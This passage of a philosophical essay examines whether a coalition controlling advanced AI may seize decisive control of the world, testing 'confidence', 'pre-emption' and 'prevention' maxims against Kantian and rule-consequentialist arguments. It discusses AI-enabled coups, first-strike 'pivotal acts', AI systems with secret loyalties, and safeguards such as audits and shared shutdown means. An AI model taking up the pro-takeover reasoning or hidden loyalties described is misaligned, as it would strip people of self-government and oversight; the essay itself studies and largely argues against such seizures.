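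The strongest point in favour of a single ruler is that sharing power also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. If people carried out even a small share of such threats, they could destroy much of the value of the future, especially if bad things matter more than good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that any legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. A ruler with decisive control faces no such threats, but a mistaken ruler might do terrible things without being threatened.

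MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if we survive, at roughly 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. His earlier estimate was below 1 per cent, but he raised it after considering arguments like these. The figure covers all the futures in which we survive, including those in which a few people hold power, so it is not an estimate of *s*. If half of those futures were shared ones, for example, and the rest were worth nothing, the shared ones would average 10 to 20 per cent. With *w* at 0 and *c* at 0.05, the confidence maxim would then require *p* to exceed a threshold between 0.15 and 0.25. One of our three coalitions would therefore need to have a 45 to 75 per cent chance of having the right values between them, which is high if only a narrow range of values is right.

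MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that someone who expects little agreement about values should not simply pursue power. A person who starts with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold in a lifetime and still hardly affect the future. They could do more good by working on the assumption that people, and perhaps other beings, would come to agree about values under good conditions. But MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, as a coalition on the verge of decisive control could. Their argument therefore gives A little reason not to seize power.

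### Would a single ruler be worse than average?

People who fear concentrated power usually expect a single ruler to have bad values, because the struggle for power favours the ruthless, a ruler surrounded by dependants hears few objections, and nobody else has anything to trade. Someone more hopeful can reply that seizing power with AI might take less scheming and more technical foresight than past coups. Highly persuasive AI may also ruin public debate even if power remains widely shared, and a ruler who worried about being wrong could set up new ways of testing her own views. The average person's values may not be very good either, so a single ruler's values need not be worse than average.

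Suppose that is right, and that one person in 10,000 has the correct values. A ruler chosen at random would then have a one in 10,000 chance of holding them. In a shared world, people with the correct values would have about one ten-thousandth of the power. If the value of the future is proportional to the power such people have, the two arrangements are equally good on average, and a single ruler only adds risk.

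In the model, this means that *s* equals *p* + (1 − *p*)*w*, and the confidence maxim does worse by exactly *c*, the loss caused by the struggle. So the coalitions have to be better than average by enough to make up for that loss.

Trade raises the standard further, because it can give people with the correct values more than their proportional share. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a simple model of this. Most people in the model care little about distant galaxies, but one in 10,000 wants to use them in the best way, and another one in 10,000 wants them for something incompatible. A single ruler picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of using the galaxies well. If a million people share power, each minority will have about a hundred members, so roughly half of the galaxies will be put to the best use.

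This result depends on most people not wanting the galaxies. If more than about a tenth of people had rival plans, a few people with the correct values would get little. The essay also accounts for the risk that someone with power would destroy everything, which rises with the number of power-holders. In its models, the best number of power-holders is somewhere between 10,000 and a million, although Forethought's overall best guess is higher. Even 10,000 is far more than the nine engineers who founded Coalition A.

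### The most confident group acts first

A's members may say that they are not a random sample, because they have thought hard about what is right and have become confident. But confidence can be a poor guide even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases in which several agents who care only about the common good could each start something that affects everyone. Each agent relies on her own estimate of whether the initiative would do good, so a harmful initiative will go ahead if even one of them overestimates it by enough. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with auctions, in which the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize.

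If each of *N* agents independently has a chance *e* of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ. Suppose twenty groups share A's doctrine, any of them could seize power, and a takeover would do harm even by the doctrine's own standards. If each group has a 5 per cent chance of getting this wrong, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The whole world would then have to live with the result, even if the other nineteen groups had judged correctly.

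The groups in this example share a doctrine because the formula assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. That is not true of takeovers by A, B and C, so the curse describes them less exactly. The 64 per cent figure also assumes that the groups err independently. If they all rely on the same advisers, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance will be lower, though never below 5 per cent.

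Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Agents can share their evidence, but A, B and C have already heard one another's arguments. Agents can also require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In a version of the model with random errors of a standard size, a lone agent should go ahead if she estimates the value to be above zero. Each agent should require an estimate of 0.54 if there are two agents, and 1 if there are four. A group considering a takeover should in effect ask whether it would still favor the plan if it learned that every other capable group had decided against it.

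If neither remedy works, agents can follow a law, a vote or some other shared procedure while keeping their own opinions, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the best rule-consequentialist code would include such a norm. They also consider giving a vote to everyone affected, not only those capable of acting. Leaving the others out would skew the result, since some of them may have chosen not to develop the capability because they thought it would be wrong to use it.

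Deference has drawbacks too. The curse also applies when any one party can block a good initiative, as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can with their vetoes. Shared institutions of that kind would lower *s*. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that many of history's advances came from mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the secret Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasizes this concession. But Ellsberg gave other people information and left them to decide what to do with it. A takeover removes their power to decide, and if it is a mistake, nobody can correct it.

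### Does the test collapse into judging single acts?

For about thirty years from the mid-1960s, most philosophers thought that rule-consequentialism faced a fatal dilemma. David Lyons pressed part of it in a 1965 book, arguing that the theory collapses into act-consequentialism. If rules exist to produce good results, then adding an exception for every case in which breaking a rule would do more good must improve the rule. Once we have added them all, the rules require exactly what act-consequentialism requires.

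The truth maxim is an exception of this kind. Adding it to the sharing rule gives "No group takes decisive control, except a group that in fact holds the correct values". Suppose one of the three coalitions is right and everybody complies perfectly. The right coalition then takes over without a struggle, and the future is worth 1, compared with 0.3 for plain sharing in the first row of the table. It seems a rule-consequentialist must prefer the rule with the exception.

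Hooker replies that we should compare rules by what happens when people accept them, including their mistakes in applying them. He argues that long lists of exceptions are hard to teach and tempt people to believe that an exception covers whatever they want to do. They also destroy trust, because we would have little confidence in people who accepted such heavily qualified rules. When A, B and C accept the truth maxim, each believes that the exception applies to itself, as Bayle's sects did. The success rate falls back to at most one in three and the struggle returns, so the rule is worth no more than 0.23.

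Hooker gives a similar reply to the suggestion that the best code would contain the single rule "Maximize the good". Once people knew that everyone had accepted this rule, they would expect others to steal and kill whenever that seemed to do more good, and "trust would break down". A coalition about to finish its system would read the rule as permission to take over.

These replies show that the two theories give different verdicts, but they don't show that rule-consequentialism must forbid takeovers. If sharing goes as badly as in the second row of the table, the confidence maxim passes even when everyone's mistakes are counted.

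Critics then say that if the theory avoids collapse, it must be incoherent, because it chooses rules for their good results and then forbids acts that would have better results. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes the philosopher Wiland, who finds it "rather arbitrary" to use the good to explain why rules are correct and then refuse to judge acts by it. Hooker answers with the example of an imaginary woman called Sue. She wants to act in ways she can defend impartially, and producing as much good as possible is not her overriding aim. She thinks rule-consequentialism gives the best account of which rules are impartially justified, so she can keep a rule without contradicting herself even when breaking it would do more good.

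Sue's answer is only as strong as her reason for accepting the theory. Hooker thinks the best argument for the theory is that it fits our moral convictions and gives them an impartial justification. A's members want above all to produce as much happiness as possible, so this argument does not persuade them. They could accept the sharing rule only as a means to happiness, and would have to ask in each case whether following it was still the best means.

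### Rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused rule-consequentialists of worshipping rules. Why should A keep the sharing rule on the one occasion when breaking it would bring about the best possible future? Hooker answers that the best code tells people to break other rules when that is necessary to prevent a disaster. This exception does not permit people to break rules whenever they could do a little more good, and whether a coalition can invoke it is a separate question.

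Copp (2020), in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted*, thinks that to answer Smart properly we have to understand rule-consequentialism as a second-order theory, based on a view of what morality is for. Understood this way, it might help us decide between theories such as act-consequentialism and virtue ethics. If morality exists to help people who disagree and make mistakes live together, it was never meant for a situation in which A is certainly right. But A's members will deny that this is morality's only purpose, because they think it is also for bringing about the best future.

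Driver defends a simpler position, on which act-consequentialists can decide by rules of thumb in daily life while still judging each act by its results. They might therefore say that A's takeover would be right if it brought about the best future, although A should not have decided on it by trusting its own calculation. Hooker rejects this separation between how to decide and what is right because he follows Mill in connecting wrongness with blame. On this view, we call an act wrong only if the person deserves some punishment for it, even if only from their own conscience. We could not fairly blame A's members for keeping the best available rule, even if we later learned that their takeover would have turned out very well.

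Before the event, Hooker and the act-consequentialist would give A much the same advice in the first and third cases of the table, where relying on confidence does worse than sharing. A could reject that advice only by producing evidence that it is more reliable than other confident groups. B and C would have to be able to check that evidence, because if each coalition assessed its own reliability, all three would judge themselves more reliable than the others.

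## Seizing power to stop someone worse

Coalition A also argues that it must take control before B does. Its members say they would gladly leave the world to shared institutions, but B is about to finish its system and impose the religious law on everyone. If A holds back, they say, B will have decisive control by the end of the year.

This argument is harder to answer than A's earlier ones, because protecting people sometimes does require force. Stated as a rule, it is "Whoever believes that a worse group will otherwise take decisive control takes it first". The prevention maxim, by contrast, requires a group that stops a seizure to give the power back.

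### Why all three may strike first

B's members think a world of digital minds in place of human beings would be far worse than one under God's law, and C's members think A and B are both worse than C. The pre-emption rule therefore applies to all three. "Worse" has the same defect as "correct" in the truth maxim, since each coalition decides for itself what the word covers.

The rule adds to the confidence maxim the condition that somebody else would otherwise seize power. But once the coalitions accept the rule, this condition is nearly always met. A has reason to expect an attempt from B because B has reason to expect one from A.

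Two coalitions that would both rather share power may still attack each other out of modest suspicion. Suppose A's members value the future they would build at 1, a rival's future at 0, and a shared world at 0.8. If they strike first, they have a 60 per cent chance of success, and failure is worth 0 to them. Striking is then worth 0.6, so they would rather wait if they expected no attack. But if there is a chance *q* that B will strike while they wait, waiting is worth only 0.8 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 0.6 when *q* exceeds a quarter. B's members can make the same calculation about A, and each coalition knows that a suspicion of more than one in four is enough to make the other attack.

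Like the confidence maxim, the rule also rewards acting quickly, and in this case that leaves no one time to find out whether the rival was really planning to seize power.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on an internet forum, describes a harsher case. It supposes that advanced AI systems obey their owners, spread to more and more groups, and can improve themselves in hiding, so that whoever attacks first will probably win. The post likens this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, where each player does better by betraying the others whatever they do. In the calculation above, waiting is best if the others wait, so inspections that lower *q* could prevent an attack. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance isn't enough because each group gains by attacking even if the others wait, so something has to make attacking less rewarding.

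The post's author came to expect that the first groups to control such systems would attempt a "pivotal act", a drastic step to stop anyone else from building a rival system, even at great risk. A commenter objected that if the first attack wins, a protective first strike must be feasible too. The author replied that such a strike might still be bloody and that decent people would put it off, so the worst actor would tend to move first. This is an argument for prevention, but it counts against the pre-emption rule, because the people with the fewest doubts about themselves will be the first to use a rule that lets them strike when they think their rivals are worse.

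A clear lead improves A's odds of taking control but weakens its excuse for doing so. If A is four months ahead, B cannot take control during those months, and A can spend them publishing what it knows about B, asking for inspections and helping governments defend themselves.

### Korsgaard's two standards

Kant held that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, which seems to leave good people helpless against bad ones. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) tries to show how a Kantian can resist evil without giving up Kant's ideal.

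On her analysis, Kant's universal law formula permits the lie to the murderer, but his humanity formula forbids it. She takes the humanity formula to rule out any act to which the other person could not possibly agree. People can agree to something only if they know what is going on and have some power over it, so the formula rules out deception, which removes the knowledge, and coercion, which removes the power. A takeover fails this standard because it works only if other people are powerless to stop it. But forcibly stopping a takeover also fails it.

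Korsgaard therefore proposes a two-level theory, modelled on Rawls's distinction between principles for a society in which everyone acts justly and principles for dealing with injustice. In ordinary life, we must live up to the humanity formula. When doing so would make us tools of evil, the formula becomes a goal to work towards, and we may do some things it forbids. Even then, we must still follow the universal law formula, because we cannot be justified in doing what others in the same circumstances could not also do. She compares this with Kant's laws of war, in which peace remains a nation's guiding goal even while it fights.

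A could draw on Korsgaard's argument that the murderer treats your honesty as a resource, and that you owe it to yourself not to let him. B may similarly be counting on A's scruples.

But she also says that we may resist people because of their methods, not their purposes. Her example is a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey to find deserving people to give money to. His purpose is good, but because he is deceiving you, her argument does not rule out lying to him, though she thinks it would be better to tell him that you know what he is doing. The same reasoning allows A to resist B because B is about to overrule everyone by force. The falsity of B's religion gives A no further justification, and the reasoning would equally allow B to resist A. If A seizes power first, it uses the same method that justified resisting B, and everyone else may then resist A.

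Korsgaard also rejects the common-sense view that we may break ordinary rules when the results of keeping them would be "very bad". This view leaves unclear how bad the results must be, and why slightly bad results don't also justify breaking a rule. In Rawls's theory, mere inefficiency cannot justify limiting liberty, but a threat to liberty itself can. By this standard, force against coalition B must serve the shared self-government that it temporarily breaks. Disabling B's system could serve shared self-government, but permanent rule by coalition A would end it, however happy A's subjects were.

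Pruss disputes her starting point. He argues that the universal law formula also forbids the lie, which would remove the difference between the formulas that the second level is meant to address. His objection matters less for a coalition that acts openly, because force against a would-be ruler works at least as well when everyone is known to use it, whereas the lie depends on what the murderer believes.

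Korsgaard recalls in a footnote that Samuel Johnson said he would lie to the murderer, and that Cardinal Newman thought it better to knock the man down and call the police. Newman's advice is the prevention maxim on a small scale, since the person following it stops the crime himself and leaves the rest to a public authority.

### The disaster clause

Rule-consequentialists have their own exception, Hooker's rule that people should break other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. A's members will say that no disaster could be greater than permanent rule by B.

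How bad a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule to prevent it depends on the rule. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, points out that using the same threshold for every rule would give absurd results. If one death never counted as a disaster, it would be wrong to break a promise to save a life, and if one death always counted, it would be right to cut off one person's legs to save another's life.

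She then takes up a puzzle from Leonard Kahn (not the Kahn who replied to Parfit about mixed maxims). A demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to a woman called Harriet. John should obviously lie. The puzzle is when the lie would become wrong if the number of victims fell one at a time. Woollard thinks John should lie to save even one Londoner, but the puzzle returns if he must cut off Harriet's finger instead. Kahn believes that the best rules would draw a precise line. Woollard replies that people have to learn these rules, and that they would find it very hard to see a great moral difference between 5,000 victims and 4,999. The clause will therefore have unclear cases, and she thinks it is a strength of Hooker's theory that it allows for them.

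On her reading, the rule against taking decisive control should yield only to an enormous disaster, because breaking it harms so many people so permanently. This stops A from seizing power to prevent a recession or a bad election result, but it doesn't rule out A's actual excuse, which is that B would otherwise win. A's members think B's victory would mean the loss of trillions of happy lives, B's members think A's victory would end the life God intended for humankind, and C's members expect either victory to destroy nearly everything they care about. If a rival's victory counts as a disaster, the exception permits every confident group to seize power, just as the confidence maxim did.

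The clause can avoid this if it defines the disaster as *anyone* taking decisive control. A's takeover would then be one of the disasters to be prevented. A's members may answer that if somebody is bound to win, they should be allowed to choose the lesser disaster. One takeover can be much worse than another, but each coalition ranks its own as the least bad.

A, B and C would agree that a fourth group, D, was worse than any of them if D were about to release something that would kill everyone. All of their members, or at least most, would rather live under a rival than die. In the value model used for the rule-consequentialist test, extinction scores 0, so even a ruler with mistaken values is better than D if that ruler's future is worth anything. A's rivals have no motive to exaggerate the danger in A's favour, so their agreement is a useful check on whether the disaster is real.

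A's members may also complain that restraint is pointless when others do not practise it. David Lyons made this objection to rule-consequentialism in 1965. If the best rules require everyone to make some sacrifice for the environment, and nobody else is doing so, the theory seems to demand a sacrifice that achieves nothing. According to Hooker, Parfit replied that the rules should be the best ones across different rates of acceptance, and that one of them would release people from sacrifices that do no good.

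A need not disarm while B arms, but that does not entitle A to seize power. A's restraint does some good even if B shows none, because it leaves one fewer group racing and gives C less reason to join in. When other people fail to do their part, we may have to do more than our own. If ten people have fallen overboard and nine of the ten passengers on deck do nothing, the tenth should throw more than one lifejacket, but he does not gain a right to command the ship.

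According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holly Smith points out that what the best code should say about enforcement depends on what the minority who reject the code believe instead. Little enforcement is needed if their rules are nearly the same as everyone else's, but a code without strong enforcement will fail if their rules conflict dramatically with the others. A coalition bent on ruling everyone is a minority of the second kind, so the companion rules to the sharing rule have to be strong.

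### What people in the AI debate propose

Some AI alignment researchers accept that a few people may have to act without the world's agreement. They would prefer a competent international effort to manage the arrival of advanced AI, but they do not expect one in time, and they think doing nothing would probably kill everyone. They also think that those who act must not decide what the future will be like. If the Romans had made their morals permanent, we would still live by them, and our descendants may think as badly of our morals as we do of the Romans'. On this view, the group that ends the emergency should make the world safe and then leave the future to a process that lets people's values develop. It should not matter which group does this, because if it is done properly, the group's own opinions will not affect the outcome.

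This is much better than the pre-emption rule, and a sincere Coalition A could adopt it. Its weakness is that the group has to choose the process. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, raises this difficulty in an essay on how to treat beings whose values differ from ours. He discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that programmers who could take over the world should have their AI carry out what humanity as a whole would want if it were wiser and better informed, rather than what they themselves want. Carlsmith asks why the process should include only human beings if the interests of some AI systems also matter morally. He may well be right to question this. But if AI systems are included, A could create trillions of digital minds that share its love of happiness, hand power to an assembly in which each has a vote, and truthfully say that it had given up control.

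Carlsmith also gives the best account of when conflicting values justify force. He imagines people who are kind, honest and law-abiding, and unusual only in wanting to spend their money on making paperclips. They prosper through fair dealing until they control most of the world's resources. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly everything within reach became paperclips. Still, he distinguishes between defending oneself against aggressors, competing with people who want different things, and becoming an aggressor "in pursuit of the stuff-you-prefer". He warns that the more differences in values we allow to justify violence, the more we are asking either for violence or for everyone to have the same values.

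So coalition A may not use force merely because coalition B is winning. If B's missionaries converted most of the world and the faithful then voted for the religious law, A could argue, campaign and seek protection for dissenters, but not use force, because B would not have seized power. If B used an AI system to overrule governments, A could resist. Carlsmith admits that liberal principles are not neutral and that their boundaries are often hard to draw. Most liberals would enter a private home to stop child abuse, or cross a border to stop genocide. But both exceptions concern what people do to others, and neither permits force against people merely for having a poor idea of a good life.

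Forethought focuses on preventing the choice from arising. Its *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train their AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and write these rules into their model specs, the documents that describe how a system is meant to behave. It also says that outside auditors should check systems for secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person or group. Developers should disclose what their systems can do and how they are using their computing power, and share the capabilities themselves with several independent parties. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

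Most of these measures weaken the pre-emption argument. If A can see how B is using its computers, A's estimate of *q* can fall below a quarter. If neither side has capabilities that the other lacks, a first strike is less likely to succeed. Forethought also suggests that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and that even the most powerful have good reason to support such safeguards if they imagine not knowing who will end up in control. It concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, though one person could not remove some of them, such as oversight by another branch of government. The proposals also need to be in place before AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup. They offer little guidance to a coalition that has no safeguards in place and finds that its rival will act next week.

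### Testing the prevention maxim

For that emergency, A can adopt the prevention maxim, which reads, "When another group is about to take decisive control and we can stop it, we will stop it, by force if necessary, and return power to shared institutions, so that nobody rules everyone else without their agreement." We can run the tests on it in the same order as on the other maxims.

1. **Tailoring.** The maxim contains no names. When the parties change places, A has to accept that C may stop A, which a coalition with no wish to rule can do. The revealing question is whether A would also stop a group that shares its own doctrine. If nine other engineers were about to seize power for the sake of happiness and A would let them, then A's real maxim is to stop only those it disagrees with. It has to ask, too, whether it would still act if it were certain to lose the power a month later.

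2. **Contradiction in conception.** The method does not depend on being exceptional, because a would-be ruler is easier to stop when everyone joins in. If the threat of being stopped deters every group, there will be nothing left to prevent, and the maxim's purpose will have been achieved. B loses the ability to overrule other people but keeps the ability to vote, argue and live by its law, so the objection that a takeover destroys people's agency has much less force here. A can also will at the same moment that it stops B and that others stop A.

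3. **Contradiction in the will.** B and C can want this law, since it protects them from each other and from A. A's members can want it for the years when A is behind. The exception is a member who believes that a shared world is worth almost nothing and that A is sure to win. He could will the confidence maxim and would have to be talked out of it some other way. Hare's fanatic is in the same position, because he would not agree to be stopped.

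4. **Publicity.** A can announce this maxim without defeating its purpose, and the announcement may deter B. That satisfies even Kant's stricter principle about maxims that need publicity in order to succeed. But it might also provoke B to strike first, as the weak state in Kant's example provoked its neighbour. The maxim escapes this result only if "about to take control" means something narrower than "getting stronger", and if B knows in advance what would count.

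5. **Authority.** A is a private group, and its will does not bind anyone. Kant's followers can allow it to block B, as a passer-by may stop a murder, since blocking B imposes no new duty on B. Everyone already has a duty not to overrule the rest. Deciding what happens afterwards is a different matter, and A has no authority to do it.

6. **Rule-consequentialism.** The sharing rule needs enforcement, which is a strong reason to add a rule about prevention. The danger is that people will invoke it by mistake or as a cover for their own plans.

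Because of that danger, general acceptance of the maxim could increase the number of seizures. Suppose every intervention succeeds, a share *t* of interventions answer a real seizure, and in a share *r* the group that intervenes keeps the power. A hundred interventions then prevent 100*t* seizures and create 100*r* new ones, so the number of seizures falls only if *r* is smaller than *t*. If *t* is 25% and *r* is 30%, a hundred interventions prevent 25 seizures and cause 30. The maxim passes the last test only under conditions that raise *t* and lower *r*.

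### Telling prevention from pretext

Every group that seizes power can claim to be saving the world from someone else and promise to step down when the danger is over. Four conditions would separate A from a group that merely makes the same claim and promise. The table shows how far outsiders could verify each condition.

| Condition | What others can check | What they cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|
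| Evidence of an imminent seizure | How much computing power B is using, who has access to its system, what auditors have found | B's intentions, and loyalties hidden in its AI |
| Authorisation | Whether several independent bodies approved the action | Whether someone put pressure on them |
| The least power needed | What A did | What A holds in reserve |
| A fixed return of power | Whether others already hold the means to shut A's system down, and whether the deadline has passed | A's promise, once nobody can enforce it |

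Evidence raises *t*. A suspicious rival would have to accept it, so it should concern B's preparations and not its beliefs. C is a natural judge of A's case against B, because C fears them both. Secret loyalties are an obstacle, since Forethought expects them to be hard to detect, especially when a developer is technically far ahead of its inspectors. A may therefore know something about B that it cannot prove.

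Authorisation is the easiest condition to verify, because a vote or a court order leaves a record. One official's approval is not enough, because that official may be the one who needs stopping. Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. For emergencies that leave no time to ask, governments can agree beforehand on who may act and on what evidence. A group that acts without permission can submit to judgement afterwards, and refusing to do so would strongly suggest that it wanted power for itself.

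The third condition forbids A from governing when disabling a system or warning a government would be enough. Outsiders who can see what A does may not be able to tell what else A could do. This is a reason to have several parties carry out the intervention together, so that none of them needs exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

The fixed return of power lowers *r* the most, but it is also the hardest condition to verify while others can still object. Before A acts, they have only its promise to leave, and once A has decisive control, nobody can make it keep that promise. A deadline also fails if A can extend it by declaring that the danger continues. The "shared institutions" must be ones that the people A overruled would recognise as theirs, or A could hand power to an assembly of its own making.

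A can make the promise credible only by first giving up the means of breaking it. It could give B, C and several governments each a way to switch off its system, and agree that the system will stop on a set date unless most of them renew it. But then A never has decisive control, since others could take its power away. The safest reading of the prevention maxim is therefore that it permits using reversible power to stop a seizure.

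The remaining case is one in which A can stop B only by taking decisive control. The maxim as worded permits this, and if the alternative were certain extinction, a rule-consequentialist could approve of it, since even a rescuer who never gave up control might be better than extinction. The permission is much harder to justify against a rival who merely wants to rule. An honest A and a dishonest one would produce the same evidence, make the same promise and hold the same unchecked power the next day, so the people they rescued could not tell which they had.
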